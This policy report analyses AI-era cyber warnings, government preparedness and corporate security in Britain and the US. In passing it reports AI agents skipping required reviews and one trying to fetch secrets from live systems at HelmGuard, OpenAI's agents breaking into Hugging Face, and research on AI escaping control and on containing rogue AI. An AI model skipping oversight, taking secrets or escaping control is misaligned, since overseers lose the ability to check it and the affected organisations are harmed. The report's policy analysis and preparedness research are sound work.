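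Experiments avoid these problems because the researchers control how many false alarms each person receives. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students managed an imaginary road maintenance company. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt them before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent. A computer advised some students to salt when the chance reached 10 per cent, and others only when it reached 20, 30 or 40 per cent. Depending on the threshold, between 53 and 68 per cent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

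The 354 students in the analysis made worse decisions when the false alarm ratio was very high or very low, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling students the chance of freezing helped more. In the group that received advice at the correct 20 per cent threshold, it reduced the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991, according to LeClerc. Following the advice perfectly would have cost $920, so giving the probability removed nearly half of the avoidable cost.

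*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes a larger experiment, in which 2,000 British residents were each given 500 points and asked how many they would pay for protection from extreme weather. Over nine rounds, one group had false alarms 48 per cent of the time and another 13 per cent. When both groups received a warning in the tenth round, the first offered 305 points on average and the second 330. The cry-wolf effect was real but small, and participants responded much more strongly to the stated probability. People who had often suffered extreme weather without a warning offered more, 349 points.

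Participants in both experiments risked only small sums, so they may have been less careful than people facing a real storm. But the experiments still give agencies a good reason to publish probabilities, and a weaker reason to hold back warnings for fear of false alarms. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) says that openness can limit scepticism after a false alarm.

### How far the results apply to strategic warnings

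These results apply best to technical advisories. A security team may receive many alerts a year and can often check within days whether an attack reached its network, so it can learn which agencies to trust, much as the students learned about the computer's advice.

People hear too few strategic warnings about AI to learn what share are false alarms. A warning without a date never counts as a false alarm, though people may lose patience with it. People may also judge warnings about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control as a group, so one failed prediction could reduce trust in the others. None of the weather studies tested this.

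Another difference is that a strategic warning can prevent the harm it describes. Salting a road doesn't change the temperature, so the students could always see whether a freeze had come. If companies repair their systems after a warning and no large attack follows, the warning may have been wrong or it may have prevented one.

Stating probabilities probably helps in AI warnings as it does in weather forecasts, because people need a number to compare with their threshold for acting even if they hear only one warning. The number will be less reliable, though, because agencies can't test it against thousands of past cases as weather forecasters can.

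### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 (Y2K) problem shows how hard it is to judge a warning after people have acted on it. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers and governments warned that banks, power stations and other essential services might fail on 1 January 2000. By common estimates, organisations worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing the fault.

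Little went wrong, though there were some failures. A ground system that processed data from American spy satellites stopped working for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome.

A US Senate committee concluded that Y2K repairs had averted a crisis. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money was wasted, because countries and small businesses that did little also had few serious problems. The comparison is imperfect because some of those countries depended less on computers, and many organisations used software that its makers had already fixed for customers elsewhere.

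Tests from before the Y2K deadline are better evidence. Engineers set the clocks forward on copies of their systems, saw some of them fail, and repaired them. These tests show that the danger to those systems was real, but not how much damage the failures would have done or how quickly staff could have fixed them in January 2000.

The cost-loss rule suggests that both sides could be right about different systems. An office that could spend £10,000 to fix a program before the deadline, or risk losing £12,000 afterwards, should have paid for the fix only if failure was more than 83 per cent likely. A bank that risked losing £1 million should have paid the same £10,000 if the chance of failure was above 1 per cent. We can't tell from the total bill which case was more common.

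The Y2K warning was unusually easy to check because the problem had a known cause and an exact date, yet people still disagree about whether the warning was right. AI warnings have neither advantage, so whoever issues one should record in advance what they expect to happen if nobody acts. Some of the Y2K planning was useful regardless of who is correct. *Doomsday Readiness* (Skinner, 2026) quotes James Kendra, a disaster researcher at the University of Delaware, as saying that Y2K had "sparked a lot of thinking about preparedness".

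### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced a terrorism alert system with five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe risk. Officials never lowered the national level below yellow, the middle colour, and raised it to orange several times. In most of these alerts, they did not name a place or target, or tell the public to do anything except stay vigilant.

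A colour gave people neither a probability nor the size of a possible loss, so they could not use the cost-loss rule. In early 2003, with the country at orange and going to war in Iraq, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were having to spend about $70 million a week on extra security. Spending that much to prevent an attack that would do $10 billion of damage was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 0.7 per cent a week. If the extra security would have stopped only one attack in ten, the threshold was 7 per cent a week. Mayors could not tell from an orange alert whether the risk was that high.

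Some alerts were more precise. In August 2004 officials raised the level only for financial institutions in New York, New Jersey and Washington. In August 2006 they raised it to red for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. Companies and airlines could act on these alerts, while people elsewhere could ignore them.

The system's vagueness also made it easier to distrust. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in 2009 that colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political. The level did not change, but changing the colour without publishing the reasons could not have settled such doubts. In April 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe the threat, recommend steps and expire on a stated date unless officials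 renew them.

### What a checkable warning would state

The cost-loss rule shows most of what an audience needs from a warning about AI. People can estimate the loss (*L*) only if the issuing agency describes the harm and who might suffer it. To judge the probability of that harm (*p*), they need the agency's level of confidence and the time span the warning covers. They can't work out the cost of acting (*C*) until they know what action the agency wants. The agency should also state what would show that the warning was wrong, because otherwise nobody can count its false alarms.

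The table applies these five criteria to the main warnings of 2026. "Partly" means the speaker addressed the point but left out something important.

| Warning | Harm | Time span | Confidence | Action | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes statement, June | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| NCSC forecast on AI-powered malware, November | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
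| AISI letter with Burnham's statement, November | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| NSA encryption warning, December | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Joint US encryption statement, December | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| MI6 speech in Doha, December | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |

The NCSC's forecast does best because it gives a specific event, a period and a graded probability. It would fail if no such attack happened by 2028, though the NCSC would first have to define "AI-powered malware" and say whether it meant the start or the end of that year. The Five Eyes officials said "months" but gave no date for the attacks themselves, so they get only partial credit. AISI's directors expressed their uncertainty in words, which is better than omitting it but doesn't give a minister a number to compare with a threshold.

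The NSA gave operators precise instructions. It even told them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, CBS News reported. The owners of classified networks can follow these instructions without knowing the probability, because the NSA has in effect made the cost-loss decision for them. Everyone else had to guess how worried the agency was. In the Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times carried, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda called the statement "not business as usual", while Joseph Hall of the company Quantum Secure Encryption thought the government was not issuing a dire warning.

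Secrecy explains why the NSA did not describe the discovery, but the agency could have said how confident it was and when it would next review the warning without helping attackers. The scores measure only how well an audience can use a warning and later check it, not whether it is true, so a vague warning may still be right.

The Five Eyes officials could also have made their statement checkable without revealing secrets. For example, Richard Horne of the NCSC could have given a 60 per cent chance that Britain would have more nationally significant cyber incidents in the year to August 2027 than the 204 it had in 2024–25. A correct forecast would not show that AI had caused the increase, and a single miss would prove little, since 60 per cent forecasts should fail four times in ten. But after a few dozen such forecasts, company directors could see how often the agency had been right and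 decide how far to trust its next one.

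## Whole-of-society preparedness and the part of government

A single organisation can use the cost-loss rule to decide whether a precaution is worth its price, but the rule works less well for damage that spreads from one organisation to another. A hospital can buy its own generator but can't make the water company buy one, and it will have to turn patients away if the water supply fails. Someone has to decide who prepares for what, and in practice the government does.

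### What the term means

Preparedness means making arrangements before a harm occurs, to limit the damage and speed recovery. In whole-of-society preparedness, government, companies and households each have an assigned part.

Officials often use "preparedness" loosely, alongside "prevention", "resilience" and "civil defence". Prevention lowers the chance that a harm happens. Resilience is a system's capacity to keep working under strain or to recover quickly, and preparedness is one way to achieve it. Civil defence, in its older sense, means protecting civilians in wartime with shelters, sirens and rescue teams.

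Suppose criminals try to lock a hospital's patient records. Prevention means installing a software patch that keeps them out. Preparedness means having paper forms and nurses who have practised using them. The hospital is resilient if the criminals get in and surgeons can still operate the next morning. Civil defence applies only in war, though several countries now use the same staff and plans for war and peacetime emergencies.

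The hardest part of the definition to meet is "assigned". A government that only tells everyone to be ready has not assigned anything, because each group can assume that another will act.

### From total defence to the Five Eyes statement

Whole-of-society preparedness comes largely from the Nordic countries. During the Cold War, Sweden, Norway and Finland had small populations and a powerful neighbour, so they planned to use the whole country in a war and not just the army, an approach they called total defence. Under Swedish law, the state can still require any resident aged 16 to 70 to help. Sweden let much of its civil planning lapse after the Cold War and resumed it in 2015. Finland kept more of its system and widened it to cover pandemics and power failures. Its National Emergency Supply Agency stocks essentials such as fuel and grain, and brings competing companies together to plan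 for shortages.

In 2024 former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö wrote a report for the European Union on preparedness. The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) builds on it and adopts three principles. An "all-hazards" approach uses one set of arrangements for all hazards, including floods, sabotage and disease. "Whole-of-government" means local, national and EU bodies work together, and "whole-of-society" adds citizens, businesses, charities and scientists.

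The Commission admitted that EU crisis management was mostly reactive and scattered across institutions, with no joint assessment of how one failure causes another, and that society, including business, had played only a limited part. Its 30 proposed actions include a task force of companies and public authorities, regular exercises across sectors, and guidelines to help people manage on their own for at least 72 hours. But the Commission promised only to assess whether a preparedness law was needed, and most of the powers belong to the member states.

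The strategy's opening list of threats includes cyberattacks and disinformation but not AI. For many purposes this makes no difference, since a hospital without power needs the same generator whether the cause was a storm or an AI agent. An all-hazards plan is less useful where the response depends on the cause, as when responders have to find where an AI agent is running and switch it off.

By June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber agencies had adopted the phrase, but they applied it narrowly. In the text published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the officials call for a "whole-of-society response" in a heading and add that preparedness helps to contain breaches before they become major crises. Under that heading, they address only boards and executives. They give households nothing to do and do not set out the governments' own share of the work.

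### What Britain has announced

The Prime Minister's Office set out most of Britain's new measures on 30 November, four days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The table groups these measures by the job each would mainly help with.

| Measure | Main job | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Detecting and containing incidents | Before Parliament |
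| AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by the prime minister | Deciding who leads | Announced |
| Rapid review of every department's cyber defences | Keeping services running | Ordered |
| Extra £500 million in the Budget | Testing AI, defending public services | Allocated |
| Expert-led review of the DWP attack | Learning | Ordered |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Protecting businesses and the public | Due on 9 December |

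### Detecting an incident

A government can respond only to incidents it knows about. Britain's current cyber security rules, from 2018, cover essential services such as energy, water, transport and health, and some digital companies. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament*, these organisations have to report an incident only if it has done harm, and they have 72 hours to do so.

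The Bill would require a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, including for incidents that could have caused harm, even if they did not. It would also extend the rules to data centres, larger companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers whose failure could cause serious disruption. The NCSC would receive the notices alongside the regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill was not yet law, and the House of Lords was due to consider the latest Commons changes on 7 December.

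The extra two days could matter a great deal for software that spreads by itself. If an AI agent copied itself to new machines and the number of copies doubled every six hours, there would be 16 copies after 24 hours and 4,096 after 72. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, has warned of self-replicating AI worms. Most attacks spread far more slowly, and a deadline helps only if the victim has noticed the intruder.

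Large parts of the economy would remain outside the rules. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of a Commons debate on 16 June, includes an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said the Bill as it stood would have made no difference to that attack or to the one on the retailer Marks & Spencer. MPs also proposed extending the Bill to councils, elections and food supply. The government has since offered only a review of whether its own services should be covered, even though one of its ministries has just been attacked.

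On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. It would let the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, the technology chief of the security firm HelmGuard, objected in *Cyber security* that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. HelmGuard found its own agents skipping required reviews. One tried and failed to fetch secrets from live systems, an attempt the firm would not have to report under the Bill. Miller's company may gain from more demand for monitoring, but the argument about near misses is strong. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

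In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller and Smith could both be right, since a power can be broad and still apply too late, but much depends on the detailed rules.

The United States is trying to identify dangers in AI models before their release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That lead time is useful because, by the German government's figures, owners have about eight days to close a known flaw. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about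 the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether test results reach the people who need to install patches.

### Deciding who leads

Several bodies will have some authority during an emergency, and people lose hours if they have to negotiate over it. Under a 2016 US presidential directive, the FBI leads on pursuing the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security (which includes CISA) leads on helping victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. Officials grade each incident from 0 to 5. Level 5, an "emergency", means an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives. At level 3 or above, the agencies form a joint coordination group.

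This plan assumes there is an attacker to pursue. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI itself was the company best placed to stop them, but the 2016 directive gives AI developers no role of their own. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did call for incorporating AI into CISA's response guides. Charles Marino, a former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security, thinks the country is still catching up, according to EconoTimes' *Former Homeland Security Adviser Urges U.S. AI Cyber Preparedness* (2026). He wants the government to decide in advance whether an AI-assisted strike on critical infrastructure would be an act of war. This is his private view, but arguing over that question during an attack would be dangerous.

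In Britain, the NCSC's most serious category is a national cyber emergency, when ministers take charge in the Cabinet Office briefing rooms (COBR). The affected department usually leads the response to smaller incidents. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reported that in November DWP staff worked with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Co-ordination Centre.

Andy Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee puts the prime minister in charge of AI policy. His office did not say whether the committee would also manage an AI emergency or leave that to COBR. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes him as saying he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. The arrangement is new, and no real AI emergency has tested it yet.

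### Containing the damage

Containment usually means switching something off, as the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did when it took its online services down. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) reported that the Bill, as introduced, would let the technology secretary order regulators and companies to act against a threat to national security, for instance by separating a high-risk network from others.

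Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed going further. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow ministers to have "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Someone or something has compromised an important computer system.
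2. An AI system in a data centre caused this or contributed to it.
3. The result could be catastrophic, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and companies could go to the High Court, which could award compensation. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, rehearse shutdowns, and put safeguards in place before restarting. Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs backed the proposal, one of the amendments grouped for debate on 16 June.

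The rehearsals are the best part of the amendment, because an untested shutdown may fail or do more harm than expected. For example, the data centre running the AI system that a minister wants to stop may also host a hospital's records. A British minister can't switch off a data centre in Virginia, and the first condition means that a minister can act only after something has gone wrong.

In June 2026, the US government used a different tool, the export control on Anthropic's two most powerful models. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Lawfare. The episode showed that a government can quickly take a model off the market if one company runs it, though the same order would not work on an open-weight model. Onwurah told MPs that foreign nationals had lost access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, and gave this as an example of the risk of relying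 on American suppliers. A British hospital using the model to look for intruders would have lost that defence because of a US government decision.

Research on loss of control mostly starts from the steps of ordinary emergency planning. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil and colleagues examined the US government's readiness for three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a model, and a user bypasses a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. They found gaps in the government's ability to respond and recommended planning for each scenario in advance. In RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani and colleagues divided the response into detection, escalation and containment. Escalation, which means telling someone with the authority to act, is easy to neglect, as OpenAI's reported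 delay over the German website suggests.

Containing an agent that still runs on its developer's computers can be as simple as cutting its internet connection, cancelling its passwords and stopping the servers. If it has copied itself elsewhere, someone has to find every copy. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considered three options for the extreme case: shutting down the internet worldwide, damaging electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. He doubted that they would work well, and the first two would themselves be disasters. This is a strong reason to focus on the first hours of an incident, or on preventing an escape.

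### Keeping essential services running

The DWP attack is the best recent British example of this job. Burnham said staff had followed "a well-rehearsed plan". Some online services stayed down for more than 48 hours, and the department put 600 extra people on its telephone lines. The rehearsal seems to have worked, but the attack did not stop pension and benefit payments, and losing the payment system would have required much more than extra telephone staff.

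Many government IT systems are in poor condition. Computer Weekly's *UK government under-prepared for catastrophic cyber attack, hears PAC* reports that the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found significant gaps in 58 critical systems assessed in 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 older systems were. In May 2025, Al Shemary's *Government cyber defences not prepared for evolving threat from ‘hostile states’* reported a government estimate that 28 per cent of public sector IT is outdated. Some of these systems may have been repaired since then.

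The government also does not know how much it depends on its suppliers. Onwurah said that Amazon and Microsoft have an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market, in which customers rent computers over the internet. She had spent seven years asking how far departments relied on the two companies, and found that nobody keeps track across government. Without that information, planners cannot tell which services would fail together. Marino proposes that sensitive organisations keep backup computers disconnected from the internet. These are expensive and go out of date unless staff maintain them, so they make most sense for a few functions that must keep running in any emergency.

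The extra £500 million is for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It adds to £200 million from the previous spending review. Britain has about 32,000 schools, so each would receive less than £16,000 even if schools got all of the new money. One attack on the council in Redcar, in north-east England, cost £10.4 million. The money will go further if the government spends it on shared services, such as a central team that monitors many councils at once.

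### Recovering and learning

Recovery can take much longer than the attack. Jaguar Land Rover's factories were shut for more than a month, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company and its suppliers. A guarantee costs the taxpayer nothing if the borrower repays, but this one was three times the size of the new cyber budget. The Bill would not have required the company to take precautions. If large firms come to expect such help, they will have less reason to pay for their own protection.

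The government tries to learn through reviews, and MPs have reason to ask what happened to the earlier ones. In May 2025 the Public Accounts Committee called for a major audit of government IT. Eighteen months later Burnham ordered a rapid review of all departments' defences. AI may have changed enough in between to justify a new review, but if the audit had produced a current list of weak systems, the review would mostly need to update it. The government has also been working since 2022 to make the public sector able to withstand cyberattacks by 2030. The action plan due on 9 December will be easier to judge if it names the bodies responsible and gives them deadlines and budgets.

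### A week without card payments

An example shows how the jobs fit together. Suppose that card machines across Britain stop approving payments at nine on a Monday morning. Hackers have wiped the servers of an IT company that several payment firms use, and repairs will take a week. Phone payments that use a stored card fail too. Power, cash machines and bank transfers still work.

| Day | Government | Companies | Households |
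|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treasury leads, with the Bank of England, the financial regulator and the NCSC; tells the public what still works | IT company reports the attack; banks check that they are clean | Pay by cash or transfer |
| 1 | Helps cash reach the places that are running out | Shops accept delayed card payments; cash carriers add deliveries | Buy only what they need |
| 3 | Helps people who cannot pay; decides who is reconnected first | IT company files its full report and tells affected customers | Check on neighbours without cash |
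| 7 | Confirms it is safe to reconnect; starts a public review | Restore service in stages; settle delayed payments | Check statements for fraud |

On day 0 the government's hardest job will be getting people to believe it. Criminals will send messages asking people to "verify" their cards, and real notices will look much the same. In a survey for Exclaimer, a company that sells email tools, 46 per cent of 1,000 British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Ministers should therefore use broadcasters and official websites, where people can check the news for themselves. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that the AI minister recommended a second bank account on 2 December. That would help if one bank failed, but in this case both cards might well depend on the same broken system.

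By day 1, the supply of cash limits what people can buy. If the 50,000 people in a town each spend £20 a day on essentials, they need £1 million a day, and 30 cash machines holding £60,000 each would be empty in less than two days. The notes would still be in the town's tills, and could be spent again if carriers returned them to the machines each night, so vans and drivers are a tighter constraint than the number of banknotes.

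Shops could also take card payments offline, with the machine storing each payment and sending it when the system returns. Some customers' accounts might then turn out to be empty. Sweden's central bank and payment companies set a target of July 2026 for making such payments possible for food, medicine and fuel. If 2 per cent of offline payments of £50 failed, shops would lose £1 a sale on average. A government could expect most shops to take part if it agreed beforehand who would bear that loss. Negotiations that began on the first day of an outage would probably not finish before cash ran out.

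Day 3 shows a weakness in the Bill. The IT company would have to identify and inform affected customers only after filing its full report, which it has 72 hours to do. A payment firm could wait until Thursday for a notice it needed on Monday, unless its contract required one sooner. By then, people who live from one benefit payment to the next are in trouble because the money reaches their accounts but they can't spend it in shops. Councils could hand out vouchers if somebody has already printed them and shops have agreed to accept them.

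On day 7, the NCSC and the companies will face pressure to reconnect everything at once. If the intruders left a way back in, the attack could start again, so they should reconnect supermarkets, pharmacies and fuel stations first and watch for trouble. EU officials have begun to look at the problem. The preparedness strategy's action plan includes an assessment of whether financial services could keep payments going in all circumstances.

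### Resilience, prevention or speed

People who accept that AI is dangerous still disagree about what governments should do first. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, calls societal resilience the most neglected defence. Kapoor and Narayanan had already made the main argument for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which says that because experts disagree deeply about where AI is heading, governments should favour measures that help no matter who turns out to be right. Better backups, for example, help against criminals, hostile states and escaped agents, and they do not depend on any AI company behaving well. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that restricting powerful AI to a few firms could make society more fragile, because everyone would rely on the same few systems.

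The case for putting prevention first rests on harms that allow no recovery. Suppose a harm has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a year and would cost £1 billion, for an expected loss of £100 million. Halving the chance through prevention would cut the expected loss by £50 million, and so would halving the damage through preparedness. But preparedness cannot reduce the damage from human extinction or permanent loss of control, so the only option is to lower the chance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed preventive measures in November, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of frontier development.

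The Trump administration prioritizes rapid AI development. Its 2025 plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and its officials argue that a country that falls behind will have to live with the AI its rivals build. This argument has some merit, because defenders also need good models. But a national lead in AI protects a water company only if the company uses AI, and the administration has acted more cautiously than that title suggests. It asked for early access to models and ordered two of them off the market, which Lawfare's writers described as a licensing system in practice.

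British ministers have tried to combine speed with resilience. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave in April as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) called a pause in AI a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests. She thought other countries would carry on and leave Britain at their mercy. That is a good objection to Britain pausing alone, but not to an agreement under which everyone slows down.

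Resilience and prevention need not compete much for money, because prevention mostly concerns a handful of AI companies and the governments that can regulate them, while resilience requires work by thousands of hospitals, councils and firms. They do compete for ministers' time and for space on Parliament's agenda. Attacks like the one on DWP are already happening and are recoverable, so resilience deserves most of the domestic effort now. For irreversible harms, the claim made by Kapoor and his colleagues is much weaker, and prevention should come first even though its success is uncertain.

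### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's main proposal for prevention is international. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a Manchester Compact on AI safety based on four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
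3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second is partly a preparedness measure, because a quick report lets other countries defend themselves. The second and third are the easiest to verify, since a government can see whether a company filed a report or admitted an inspector. The first describes a result that AISI's directors say nobody knows how to guarantee. The fourth is so broad that almost any government could claim to meet it already.

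AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. If AISI's February trend continues, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete will grow almost sixfold in that time. G20 leaders' declarations are not legally binding, and President Trump has rejected international guardrails.

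The Week collected several commentators' views of Burnham's chances. Robert Booth of *The Guardian* thought the prime minister could shape how the world responds. Tom Ough of UnHerd suggested that Britain could gain influence by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. More data centre capacity might well make other governments listen. But promoting open-weight models would make it harder for Britain to keep AI away from bad actors, as its own fourth guardrail requires.

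## What companies are asked to do and how they have responded

Governments can pass laws and run exercises, but companies have to do most of the practical work. An ordinary firm, such as a retailer or a law practice, mainly protects itself and its customers. An operator of an essential service, such as a bank or a water company, also has to consider everyone who would suffer if the service stopped, and is usually regulated. AI developers make the technology the warnings are about, so agencies ask them to let outsiders test it, to report what goes wrong and to help other companies defend themselves.

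### The five actions

In their June statement, the Five Eyes officials asked company leaders to reduce their systems' exposure, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. Each step brings immediate expense or inconvenience, while the benefit is usually that an attack does not happen.

A firm can reduce its exposure by disconnecting whatever does not need to be on the internet. Officials told leaders, in a text from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, to question whether each system needs to be exposed at all. The main drawback is inconvenience. A shop owner who closes remote access to the tills can no longer fix them from home, and a water company may have to send an engineer to a pumping station that a supplier used to adjust from an office. Some firms also do not fully know what technology they own. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA),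 a British regulator, asked financial firms how they were preparing for frontier AI. The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* reports that using AI to look for flaws had made firms question how well they understood all their own technology.

Patching faster leaves less time to check that a patch won't break something. Suppose one patch in 200 causes an outage. A bank that installs 100 patches a month will have an outage every two months on average, and one that installs 400 will have two a month. Andrew Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* that a much larger flow of patches could become a risk to the whole financial system even without an attack. Phil Skelton of eSentire, which sells security services, said in ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*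 that banks often put serving customers ahead of patching because they work around the clock.

Firms told the FCA that their AI tools now find flaws faster than their staff can respond, even after experts have dismissed many of the findings. For example, if a tool reports 1,000 possible flaws a month, experts dismiss 800, and engineers can fix 120 of the remaining 200, the backlog grows by 80 a month. Models can also combine several minor flaws into one serious route of attack, so engineers who start with the highest severity scores may leave these flaws until last.

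Installing patches faster does not help when a system's maker no longer issues them. The firm has to replace or isolate the system, even though other software may depend on it. Managers put this off because the old system still works, and because whoever replaces it is blamed for the disruption while their successors get the benefit. The problem is hardest for operators of essential services, because they buy industrial equipment to last for decades.

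Tighter access means asking for more than a password at login, giving each account only the permissions its user needs, and closing accounts when people leave. This keeps some intruders out and limits how far the others can go. It costs little money but annoys staff. Accounts that programs use to log in to other programs are harder to manage, because changing one password may stop a system such as payroll. The law firm A&O Shearman has seen AI agents collect passwords in live attacks and test them on many systems in parallel. Its *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) explains that a victim has to cancel those passwords quickly, but that doing so may shut down a service its customers need.

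Rehearsals reveal problems that plans on paper miss, such as an emergency phone list stored on the server that attackers have just locked. An ordinary firm can run a useful exercise in an afternoon, but essential services need far more preparation. British financial regulators proposed in November that firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, without relying on backups that intruders may have corrupted, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*. The Bank of England is also considering "stand-in" facilities that could provide a minimum level of service. Keeping a spare payment system ready is expensive, so it makes sense only where a failure would harm many people outside the firm.

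The evidence about which action should come first is mixed. In the autumn attacks the NCSC described, the intruders used default or leaked passwords and careless settings, which suggests starting with exposure and access. But A&O Shearman reports that attackers often get in through known flaws in internet-facing systems, and that AI helps them turn a new patch into a working exploit within hours. Its clients are probably larger and better defended than the average victim. A firm with little money should therefore start with passwords and exposure, which are also the cheapest to fix.

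### Why small firms are most exposed

Security has fixed costs. Suppose round-the-clock monitoring costs £20,000 a year and would prevent a serious breach. For a small firm that would lose £100,000 in a breach, monitoring is worth buying only if the chance of a breach is above 20 per cent a year. For a large firm that would lose £10 million, the threshold is 0.2 per cent. The small firm may be right to refuse, but it will still be an easy target. It may also have no security staff, and it may close after a loss that a large company could absorb.

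Small firms are the most exposed in the sense that an attack on them is more likely to succeed and harder to survive. A typical small firm does not necessarily suffer more attacks than a typical large one. Small and medium-sized companies account for 90 per cent of recorded ransomware cases in Germany, but they also make up more than 99 per cent of German companies. In the British government's 2025 survey, 74 per cent of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 43 per cent of businesses overall, though large firms are better at noticing intruders.

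Small firms depend heavily on their suppliers, who have to provide much of the remedy. A hairdresser will never inspect the code behind an online booking page, but the company that runs it can patch it for thousands of customers at once. The Five Eyes officials said secure design and secure default settings "must become standard practice", and small firms would gain the most from both.

### What firms have done since the warnings

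The best official evidence covers finance. On 26 October the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey on AI with 196 respondents. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that answered the full questionnaire and, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, describe those firms rather than the whole sector. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88 per cent expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives 80 per cent, which is also the share of firms that had deployed AI agents, so the law firm may have confused the two figures.

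Lewis Silkin also reports that managers were paying more attention to finding and patching flaws, and that many firms expected to use AI security tools. These answers show concern and intentions, but the firms did worse on one measure of actual preparation. Many called their cloud providers both critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

The FCA's separate review came out on 2 September, according to TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*. The FCA found that some firms had started with small trials of AI tools to see where their repair process would get stuck, and others were asking suppliers how they would handle more patches. It did not publish the number of firms or their patching times, so the review does not show how common these steps were.

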